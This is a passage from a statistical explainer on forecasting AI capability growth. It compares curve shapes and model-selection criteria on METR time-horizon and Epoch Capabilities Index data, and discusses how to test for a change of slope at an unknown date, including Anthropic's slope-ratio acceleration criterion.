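The richer curve's BIC is 3.3 lower than the straight line's, but its AICc is 2.7 higher. Lower values are better, so the two criteria favor different curves. Halving the BIC difference and taking the exponential gives a rough Bayes factor of about 5 to 1 for the richer curve. The same calculation with AICc gives about 4 to 1 for the straight line.

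The last term of AICc causes the conflict. It grows quickly when k is large compared with n, because a curve with many constants can follow the noise in a few points. With 12 points, the richer curve must cut the RSS by 34% to score better on BIC and by 60% to score better on AICc. With 40 points, the thresholds are 17% and 12%, so AICc is less strict than BIC.

BIC approximates how probable the data are under each shape, averaged over the possible values of its constants, while AICc estimates how well the fitted curve would predict new data of the same kind. A forecaster should pick one before seeing which shape scores better on each. Both formulas assume that the points have independent errors, but the errors in METR's points are not independent. Both curves must also be scored on the same scale, so an analyst can't compare an RSS in minutes with one in doublings.

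### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

Leave-one-out predictive density tests a curve's predictions directly instead of adding a penalty. The analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest and records the natural logarithm of the probability density that the fitted curve gives the missing observation. The score is the sum of these logarithms after each observation has been left out once. If two curves' scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring curve gave the left-out data about 20 times as much probability density as the other did.

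Leave-one-out cross-validation mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps, because a removed observation usually has neighbours on both sides. Forecasters need to know how well the curve extends beyond the last point. Expanding-window cross-validation tests this by fitting the curve to the early points, predicting later ones, then adding the next point to the fit and repeating.

The January 2026 dataset is large enough for two rounds of fitting. The first fit uses GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. The second adds Claude Opus 4.5 and predicts the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

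| AI model predicted | Measured (minutes) | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 294 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 424 | 552 |

In the first round, the quadratic has 60% less RSS than the line on the four fitted points, but its prediction is off by 0.77 doublings, compared with 0.12 for the line. In the second round, the quadratic is off by 0.38 doublings and the line by 0.76. Over both rounds, the typical error is 0.61 doublings for the quadratic and 0.55 for the line. With so few rounds, one new AI model can reverse this ranking.

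### A sigmoid that had already passed its inflection

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid earlier but reported that its inflection point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. On their curve, growth in minutes per day had already started to slow by the time they published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

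These errors are in raw minutes, so early AI models have almost no influence. A curve that predicts twice the measured value adds 29 to the sum of squares for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) but about 30,000 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). On a log scale, the two errors count equally because each is one doubling.

A sigmoid can therefore miss GPT-4 badly with almost no increase in its total error. For example, a sigmoid with the same inflection point, a ceiling of 210 minutes and a steepness of 0.008 per day (values chosen here to match the later AI models) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 20 seconds. That is four doublings too low, a miss that would be obvious on METR's log chart.

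METR's exponential was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to logarithms, while Ge and colleagues scored it in minutes, and because it used a single slope for the whole period since 2019. METR (2026) lists values for seven of the 15 AI models, and all seven were released since 2023. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of just these seven values has a mean squared error of about 88 in raw minutes. Much of the error of 340 therefore comes from applying one slope to the whole series, and an exponential with a faster recent pace would avoid that part of the error.

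Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways is unfair, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it. They also offer a more detailed explanation in which a time horizon is the product of two parts:

H = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The second part, reasoning, applies only to reasoning models. If both parts follow sigmoids, reasoning can start to improve quickly just as progress in base capabilities slows, and the product of the two can look exponential for longer than either part. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, slows as each part saturates, and stops growing after the last one. In their fit, base capabilities reached their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own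 in June 2026.

The proof shows how a series of temporary gains could look like steady growth. But the plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of parts, each with a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their approach builds in the need for new breakthroughs. To support a plateau, the data would have to show that no further part is coming, and a fit to past time horizons can't show that.

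The errors that Ge and colleagues report don't settle the shape of the two parts either. The mean squared error is 204 when both parts are sigmoids and 2,875 when both are exponentials, but this gap partly reflects the choice of what to fit. They fitted the two-part curves to the probabilities of success on individual tasks, rather than minimising this error directly. If they had minimised it, the exponential version would have had an error no higher than the 340 for METR's curve, because it approaches that curve as γ₂ approaches zero.

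### What happened after the sigmoid

The simple sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in June 2025. METR's values on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last AI model in the fit, already had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks. That estimate alone did not refute the curve, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end, 318 minutes, is well above the curve's ceiling. METR's lowest corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is also about 60% above the ceiling. The lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours, is nearly five times the ceiling.

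Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the curve first among sigmoids that forecasters predicted too early, before repeated forecasts that solar power growth was about to level off. The essay accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but points out that it needn't do so while someone is analysing it.

The two-part version needs a separate check because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. METR's full-series trend, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, would have reached 16 hours around October 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached that level by May. The first large miss in both forecasts was therefore an underestimate, the opposite of the error Ge and colleagues warned about.

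These results rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes but not a later plateau. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same stated aim. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

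### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a similar conclusion about fragility with a sounder method. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon and then draws a line through the estimates. Moss instead estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, using a Bayesian version of the methods examiners use to grade students and questions on one scale. The analysis uses METR's newer task results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

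Moss modelled ability over time with a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. The four curves' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were about equally accurate. The table shows when each curve would reach a 50% time horizon of one month or 125 years of human work. Moss links the 125-year level to the AI Futures Project's forecast of an AI that automates coding.

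| Shape | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating curve | Almost never | Almost never | |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for the first level and by two and a half years for the second. The intervals are too narrow because each one leaves out the uncertainty about the curve's shape and because Moss treated the human times as exact.

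Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time limit. The data barely changed the prior distribution for the date of that limit, so a date estimated from such a fit mostly reflects the modeller's starting assumption.

The choice of shape can matter more than the definition of success. Moss distinguishes an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is much harder to reach, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two definitions give task lengths of 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes. Yet switching to the second delays the 125-year date by only 10 months with the quadratic and 20 months with the straight line, because it lowers the level without changing the pace. Some METR staff disputed the size of the gap between the two definitions, partly because Moss's analysis mixes measured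 human times with rougher guesses.

Leave-one-out scores may be a weak test of the trend in this case. If the omitted observation is one result on one task, the AI model's other results still show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Removing every result for the latest AI models would be a harder test.

Adding METR's older AI models produced a visible kink that smooth curves fit poorly, but Moss did not try a line with a corner. Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted one and reported the result in a comment on the post. The line becomes more than seven times as steep at the corner. Korenblit combined its forecasts with those of a straight line using stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best leave-one-out predictions. The line with a corner got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

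### Eight curves judged by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses expanding windows to test whether progress has sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

The eight candidates are all the shapes above except the sigmoid, plus three others: a line with at most one corner (chosen by BIC), an exponential in y, and the curve y = a + t·(b + c·ln t), which bends upwards only slowly. For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so an exponential in y is a double exponential in minutes.

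The way an analyst prepares the data can also create or hide a speed-up, so Epoch AI repeated the test with four versions:

| Version | Data used in the fit |
|---|---|
| Record at release | Only AI models that beat all earlier ones when they came out |
| Named releases | The main numbered AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for every day until a better one appears |
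| Daily interpolation | One value per day from straight lines between successive records |

Suppose the record is 100 on 1 January and rises to 110 on 1 July. On 1 April the daily maximum is still 100, while the interpolated value is 105. Both daily versions give a quiet month as much weight as a month with five releases. Interpolation avoids a problem with the daily maximum, whose flat stretches and sudden steps can make frequent releases look like faster progress.

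The first window for METR's data ended in January 2024, and the first windows for the other measures ended between June 2024 and January 2025. For each window, Epoch AI compared the curve's predictions with results from up to 12 months later, having decided in advance to focus on predictions six months ahead. To see whether the winner depended on a few data points, it also ranked the curves again after dropping single observations or blocks of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

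The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight line would predict. Across the three, the best shape was separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models. The reasoning line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast, so this shape combines a level shift with a break. But several other curves that bend upwards also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

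On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI judged the curves by later data, which gives stronger evidence than a good fit to past data. But METR's series offers only about four separate six-month periods after the first window, so the windows overlap heavily. The three measures that sped up also share many AI models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so they provide weaker confirmation than three independent measures would.

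The success of the two-line shape also doesn't prove that reasoning caused the change. Around the same time, developers increased the computing used to answer each question and trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Labeling models as reasoning models captures all of these changes together.

### Why both conclusions can stand

Moss found that a straight line fits about as well as the alternatives, whereas Epoch AI found strong evidence against a single straight line. The date ranges explain part of the difference. Moss notes that the kink, where progress sped up, is roughly at the start of the newer METR data, so most of the main analysis covers the faster period. A straight line can fit that period well even if progress was slower before it. Epoch AI's comparison needs data from both periods, and its ECI data go back to March 2022.

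Moss's straight-line fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's full-series trend since 2019 doubles every 6.5 months. So the recent pace in Moss's analysis is faster than the long-run average, even though the analysis couldn't distinguish between curve shapes.

Epoch AI and Moss also asked different questions. Epoch AI asked whether the pace had changed in the past, and judged curves mainly by their forecasts six months ahead. Moss asked which smooth curve would hold for years to come. Data can be enough to answer the first question but not the second, because a curve with a sharp corner and one that bends gradually can both fit a speed-up in 2024 and then diverge by 2030. Epoch AI could not choose between several upward-bending curves, which is consistent with Moss's result.

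Newer evidence suggests the two-line shape may be incomplete. METR's study of Anthropic compared the company's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae, and found that it had nearly doubled. That baseline mostly covers the faster period Epoch AI had identified, so the increase would be a further speed-up. Fitting straight lines to a curve that bends upwards would show two speed-ups in a row, but these could also be two separate events. In addition, one company's index is not directly comparable with METR's public series.

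### Forecasting when the data do not choose

If several curve shapes fit the data about equally well, a forecaster should give each one a prior probability, update it with Bayes' rule, and use the results as weights to combine the forecasts. Because the likelihoods are nearly equal, the weights will stay close to the priors, so the forecaster should publish the priors too.

The table gives the probability of reaching the 125-year level by the end of 2030, using two sets of weights on Moss's results. The calculation approximates each shape's uncertainty with a normal distribution.

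| Shape | Probability by the end of 2030 | Cautious weights | Weights for a bend upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | under 1% | 40% | 10% |
| Quadratic | 87% | 20% | 40% |
| Power law | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Saturating curve | about 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Combined forecast | | 31% | 63% |

The same data support a probability of 31% or 63%, depending on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Averaging the dates would hide this disagreement. The midpoint between the straight line's July 2032 and the quadratic's December 2029 is spring 2031, which is earlier than the straight line's entire 95% interval. The saturating curve has no date to average.

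Priors can come from knowledge of the causes, such as how fast companies can build data centres. For someone without that knowledge, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, which assumes that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one version, a trend that has lasted T years has an x / (T + x) chance of ending within the next *x* years. The result depends heavily on which earlier change the forecaster counts from. Counting from 2019 makes T = 7, so the chance of a change in either direction within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Counting from a possible change in early 2024 makes T about 2.7 and raises the chance to 43%.

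Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered these numbers much too conservative. Readers could see how far off she thought her forecast was because she had published percentiles.

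A forecaster should also give the date by which the curve shapes' predictions would differ enough to tell them apart. For one measurement with a standard error of 0.54 doublings, two predictions need to differ by about 1.1 doublings before the typical likelihood ratio reaches 8. In the example with a current time horizon of 320 minutes, the sigmoid differs from the straight line by that much after eight months. The hyperbola takes about a year, the quadratic 18 months and the power law 27 months. These are minimum times because they ignore uncertainty about today's level and pace.

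The measure must still work when that date arrives. METR's suite of 228 tasks can reliably measure up to 16 hours. In the example, the straight line passes that limit after just over six months, before any of the curves would have diverged. The newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues describe has longer tasks, but switching to it without retesting the older AI models could bend the line just when the data are needed to choose between the curves.

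## Testing for a change of slope at an unknown date

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that recent AI models lay above METR's long-run trend. Among models released in 2024, the time horizon doubled about every three months, compared with every seven months since 2019. They called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise". Analysts have since dated the speed-up to anywhere between early 2023 and October 2024. Because they chose the date by looking at the data, the usual test for a change of slope overstates the evidence.

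### A line with a corner

Broken-line regression fits two straight segments that meet at a corner:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the ECI score or the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, t is time in years and τ is the date of the corner. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope changes from b to b + c at that date, and c is the size of the break. If b is 2 doublings a year and c is 1, the trend is 1.5 doublings above the old line eighteen months after the corner.

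For any given τ, ordinary least squares gives the other three constants. To estimate τ, the analyst repeats the fit for many dates and keeps the date that gives the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS).

Epoch AI tested for a change of slope across the 17 AI models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, leaving out those near either end of the period. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration.

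### Why the best date needs a stricter test

The standard test for a break at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow. It compares the RSS of a single line (RSS₀) with that of a fit that allows a break (RSS₁):

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q] / [RSS₁ / (n − m)]

Here n is the number of points, m is the number of constants in the fit with a break, and q is how many more constants that fit has than the single line. Chow's original version uses two unconnected lines, so m = 4 and q = 2. For a corner at a fixed date, m = 3 and q = 1.

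Epoch AI publishes the 17 scores, so anyone can repeat the test. The table gives F for six dates.

| Date of the corner | F |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 (release of GPT-4) | 1.3 |
| 1 July 2023 | 3.4 |
| 1 January 2024 | 8.0 |
| 8 April 2024 | 10.0 |
| 12 September 2024 (release of o1-preview) | 6.9 |
| 17 December 2024 (release of o1) | 4.3 |

With 17 points, a change of slope at a date fixed in advance is significant at the 5% level if F is above 4.6, and an F of 10.0 would have a p-value of 0.007. But Epoch AI found 8 April 2024 by trying every date, and the largest of many F values is often high even when the true trend is straight.

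Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so 5,000 dates are worth far fewer than 5,000 tests. For evenly spaced points with independent normal errors of known size, the chance that the strongest corner lies more than z standard errors from zero is at most

p + (√3/π) · ln((1 − r)/r) · exp(−z²/2)

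Here p is the ordinary two-sided p-value for z, and r is the share of the period that the search leaves out at each end. With r = 0.1 and z = 1.96, the bound is 23% instead of 5%, about the same as for five independent tests. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold for z must rise from 1.96 to about 2.6. Searching to within 1% of the ends would raise the bound to 42%, because a corner near either end depends on very few points.

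A small-sample version of this correction puts the threshold for Epoch AI's data at an F of a little over 9. The observed F of 10.0 only just exceeds it, with a p-value of about 0.04, compared with 0.007 from the ordinary test. The data still support a break, but much less strongly.

This mistake still appears in software. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), which describes a system for finding and explaining breaks, calculates Chow's F at every candidate date and compares each one with the ordinary F distribution. The econometrician Donald Andrews published the correct approach in 1993. He took the largest F over all the dates and worked out its distribution when there is no break, which gives a higher threshold.

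Andrews's thresholds hold for large samples. With only a dozen or two AI models, it is safer to simulate the search:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data and note the size of the residuals.
2. Generate thousands of artificial series from that line, with the same release dates and random errors of the same size.
3. Search each artificial series for its best corner, exactly as in the real data, and record the largest F.
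4. Report the share of artificial series with an F at least as large as the real one. This is the corrected p-value.

The artificial series must also copy any other feature that could create a corner. If errors persist from one AI model to the next, the simulated errors should persist too. If the analyst kept only record-setting models, the simulation should generate all the models and then select the records.

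Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used a test of this kind in *TasteVal*, a new benchmark of research skill. An AI model designs machine-learning experiments for eight tasks, and a second AI model writes the code and runs them. One measure is how much less computing the first AI model needs than the best human expert to reach the same score. They found a break in this measure on 11 December 2025, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The doubling time fell from 14 months to 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). They chose the break date again in every bootstrap sample, so the interval includes the uncertainty about when the break happened.

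Their other measure, the final score relative to the expert's regardless of how much computing was used, shows no significant break in the same runs (p = 0.12). A forecaster therefore has to say what sped up. In this case, growth in the efficiency with which AI models reached a given result sped up, but growth in their final results did not clearly change.

### What BIC leaves out

Epoch AI used information criteria, rather than a corrected test, to compare a straight line with a line that changes slope once. The BIC was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the line with a change of slope, which Epoch AI converted to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the change. This calculation counts the date of the change as one ordinary parameter.

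BIC's usual penalty doesn't quite suit an unknown break date. The formula assumes the fit worsens smoothly as each constant moves away from its best value. But if there is no break, c is zero and every date fits equally well. Even when there is a break, the RSS can have several low points as the corner moves past individual AI models.

The same correction for searching implies that BIC would favour a corner about 15% of the time even if a straight line with independent errors had produced these 17 points. AIC, which Epoch AI also reports, would do so more than a quarter of the time. A lower BIC is therefore some evidence for a break, but choosing the model with the lower BIC doesn't limit false alarms to 5%.

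Epoch AI also drew 2,000 new samples from the 17 points, with replacement. The line with a corner had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This percentage shows how much the result depends on individual AI models, but not how often a straight trend would produce the same result. Each sample contains only about 11 different AI models on average, and BIC counts the repeated ones as extra evidence.

### A corner or a curve

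Rejecting a straight line does not show that anything changed on a particular date. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that with enough data a break test will reject a straight line and return a date even if the trend only curves steadily. This matters in climate research, where one team found no detectable acceleration in global warming with data to 2023, while another reported acceleration with over 98% confidence after adding 2024.

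If a trend is quadratic and its data points are evenly spaced, the best-fitting corner lies exactly in the middle of the period. Two more years of data would move the corner one year later, although nothing had happened on either date. The middle of Epoch AI's period is late November 2023, only about four months before the corner Epoch AI found.

Epoch AI left the comparison between the corner and smooth acceleration for later work. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 points has a BIC of 48.6, compared with 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the corner. By the usual conversion, the evidence for the corner over the quadratic is only about two to one.

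Another check is to add older data and see whether the estimated break moves. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 using AI models from 2023 onwards. When they included earlier models, the break moved to mid-2024. If the trend were curving steadily, the break would have moved earlier, so this result is slight evidence for an abrupt change of slope, though data from before 2023 are sparse.

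Vera-Valdés tests for curvature by adding a term such as t² or t·log t to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient is positive, so there is no date to search for. The test still has to allow for correlated errors, because temperatures stay high or low for months at a time. Doing so raised the 5% threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to about 2.5.

### When did the speed-up of 2024 begin?

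If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should not have begun before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's best estimate of when the ECI sped up is five months before that release, and the whole 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also falls before it. On METR's series, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would fit the explanation well.

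A forum user fitted a trend line with one change of slope to METR's series and estimated that the change came in February or March 2024. The user then repeated the fit thousands of times, each time dropping a random fifth of the AI models, and the middle 90% of the estimated dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. The real uncertainty is larger, because each repetition reused 80% of the same data points.

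Much of the disagreement about METR's series may come from how analysts date two old models. METR could no longer test the original GPT-3.5, so it tested a later version and used GPT-3.5's release date of March 2022. Epoch AI's table uses the later version's own date, September 2023, which is after GPT-4's release, so that version no longer counts as a record. The table also dates GPT-2 to November 2019 instead of February.

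The best-fitting change of slope in METR's original estimates falls in October 2024 with Epoch AI's dates and in about May 2024 with METR's own. With METR's dates, the data favour May over October by only 1.3 to 1, and over January 2023 by about 2.5 to 1, so METR's series cannot show whether the speed-up came before or after o1-preview.

The ECI's early date is less of a problem for the reasoning explanation than it seems. A broken line has to be continuous, so it can't represent a sudden jump in level. Suppose progress ran at 8 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models added 3 points at once and raised the pace to 14 points a year. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one six months earlier, in March 2024. A broken line fitted to such data would tend to put the corner too early.

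The table compares six descriptions of Epoch AI's 17 records. The count of constants includes the date only where it was found by a search, because release dates come from outside the data.

| Description | Constants | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 48.6 |
| Level shift on 12 September 2024, same slope | 3 | 161 | 46.7 |
| Corner on 12 September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 46.5 |
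| Corner on 8 April 2024, found by searching | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines before and from 12 September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 46.3 |

The fits in the last four rows are almost equally good. Separate lines that split at the release of o1-preview fit slightly better than the line with a corner in April, and use the same number of constants. This agrees with Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves, in which reasoning models had their own level and slope.

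The fits treat all points as equally precise, and only for that reason does a level shift alone look nearly as good in the table. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is about 18 points wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 5 for o3. The level-shift fit has a slope of 8.8 points a year throughout, but the eight records from September 2024 onwards follow a much steeper line, with a slope of 13.5 and a standard error of 1.2. The earlier slope is harder to estimate. After GPT-4, the record rose by less than one point in almost a year, so part of the apparent speed-up was the end of a slow period.

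A simpler check is to compare doubling times in METR's original estimates before and after October 2024, without fitting a date for the change. The record time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 29.6 in October 2024, set by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. It doubled every 196 days over that period, the same as the long-run trend. Over the next 13 months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 121 days. This timing fits the explanation that reasoning models sped up progress, but errors of half a doubling in each estimate could account for the difference.

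The scale may also affect the date. Between early 2023 and late 2024, METR's record crossed the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found from 2 to 30 minutes. Correcting for this would lower the earlier growth rate and could move the change of slope later, though it barely affects the series as a whole.

### How soon a change becomes visible

A real change of slope takes time to stand out from the noise. Suppose the doubling time falls from 196.5 days to 130.8. The pace rises from 1.86 doublings a year to 2.79, so the new trend line moves away from the old one by 0.93 doublings a year. If individual AI models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the gap takes about 13 months to reach two standard deviations.

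| New doubling time (days) | Typical distance from the trend (doublings) | Months until the gap is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 130.8 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 130.8 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 130.8 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 88.6 | 0.5 | 5 |

Even 13 months after the break, a single new AI model has only about a 50% chance of scoring two standard deviations above the old trend line. Several releases make the change easier to detect. With one record every two months for a year, the power is 84% if the errors are independent and the analyst knows both the old trend and the date of the break. Raising the threshold for z to 2.6 to allow for an unknown date cuts the power to 64%. Uncertainty about the old trend lowers it further.

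Kwa and colleagues published their paper about a year after the earliest AI models of 2024 and six months after o1-preview. If the pace changed during that year, the break would have only just started to show, so their caution was reasonable.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how long the ECI method takes to detect an acceleration. They created artificial AI models whose capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year until 2027 and faster afterwards, then gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from these scores, fitted a broken line to the record-setting models, and declared an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. When all the models sped up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months at the baseline noise level.

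Detection is this quick partly because the simulated data are plentiful and precise. An example in Ho and colleagues' appendix uses 600 AI models over ten years, each with a typical error of 0.05 units, or about one month of progress. By comparison, an error of half a doubling on METR's chart equals more than three months of progress at the long-run pace. When Ho and colleagues increased the noise from half to four times the baseline, detection took about four times as long.

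The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without any acceleration. Epoch AI's popular summary describes detection within two to three months as reliable and doesn't mention the false alarms. The paper recommends using an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

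On the real data to November 2025, the same method gave a ratio of 1.95 in April 2024. That is just below the threshold of 2, so the method would not have detected the speed-up that most of this debate is about.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses a similar test in its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new AI models. It calculates its own version of the ECI, mostly from internal benchmarks, splits the trend at an earlier AI model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview:

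| Trend split at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio more than doubles when the split moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks later. A short final segment turns a single high score into a steep slope. Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year and a new AI model scores 6 points above the line. If the split is at an AI model on the old line, and the new slope runs from there to the new AI model, the ratio is

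1 + 6 / (15 × years since the split)

This gives 3.4 for a split two months earlier, 2.2 for four months and 1.8 for six months. Reporting all three, as Anthropic did, is better than choosing one, but the spread doesn't include the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own score, which is large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic's criterion is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and each part needs different evidence. Establishing that the acceleration is twofold depends more on the interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old than on the best estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2024 speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data are compatible with either a modest change or a tripling.

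Judging whether an acceleration is sustained requires results from later AI models. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about the Mythos jump, quotes Anthropic's figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so its score is little evidence of how fast the frontier is moving, though the pattern would otherwise suggest a one-off jump.

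Anthropic calculates the slope ratio using only AI models that set a new record, so a run of releases on the old trend would leave the ratio unchanged until one of them passed Mythos Preview. The ratio can therefore stay high for months simply because no model has set a new record. To show that the pace is sustained, Anthropic would need several further records on the steeper line.

### From a change of slope to its cause

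No break test can show that a change of slope is "attributable to AI". A sufficiently precise break date can rule out causes that came later, but it can't distinguish between causes that arrived together, such as reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning. Some developers may also have expanded reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model. An early change of slope would be hard to explain by reasoning alone, but it would be consistent with a gradual increase in reinforcement learning.

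Comparing two measures can narrow down the possible causes of a break. If AI models had begun to improve faster in general, a plot of Jaffe and Sherburn's efficiency measure against the ECI, instead of release date, would be roughly straight. But the break remained when they made this plot, with efficiency doubling every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points from then on. So most of the break came from something more specific than faster growth in the ECI, such as training that particularly helped with designing experiments, though the plot doesn't show what it was.

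AI can cause faster AI progress only by increasing the output of the people and computers that build new models. Evidence for that would be a record of which advances improved a new model and how much longer each would have taken without AI. Anthropic attributes the bend at Mythos Preview to advances in human research. If that is correct, even a ratio of 4.28 would not meet the company's criterion. Outsiders can recalculate the ratio from published scores, but they can't check the attribution without access to Anthropic's research records.

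## Judging a single surprising result

Testing for a break in a trend requires many AI models, but forecasters want to react to the newest one immediately. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before it. Forecasters had predicted anything from 8 to 87 hours. To judge how surprising such a result is, we need to know how far from the old trend a new model could land if the trend had not changed.

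### How far a new point can stray

The forecaster first fits the trend without the new AI model, because a point at the end of a series pulls the line towards itself and so looks less unusual than it is. The fitted line then gives a predicted value ŷ for the new model's release date t\*. Two kinds of interval can go around that value.

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty about where the line itself is:

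ŷ ± q · s · √(1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of older points, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average of those dates. s is the typical distance of a point from the line, and q is a multiplier of about 2 that is larger for small samples. The last fraction grows as t\* moves away from t̄, because a small error in the slope shifts the line more at dates further from the average.

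The prediction interval covers where a new AI model could land:

ŷ ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

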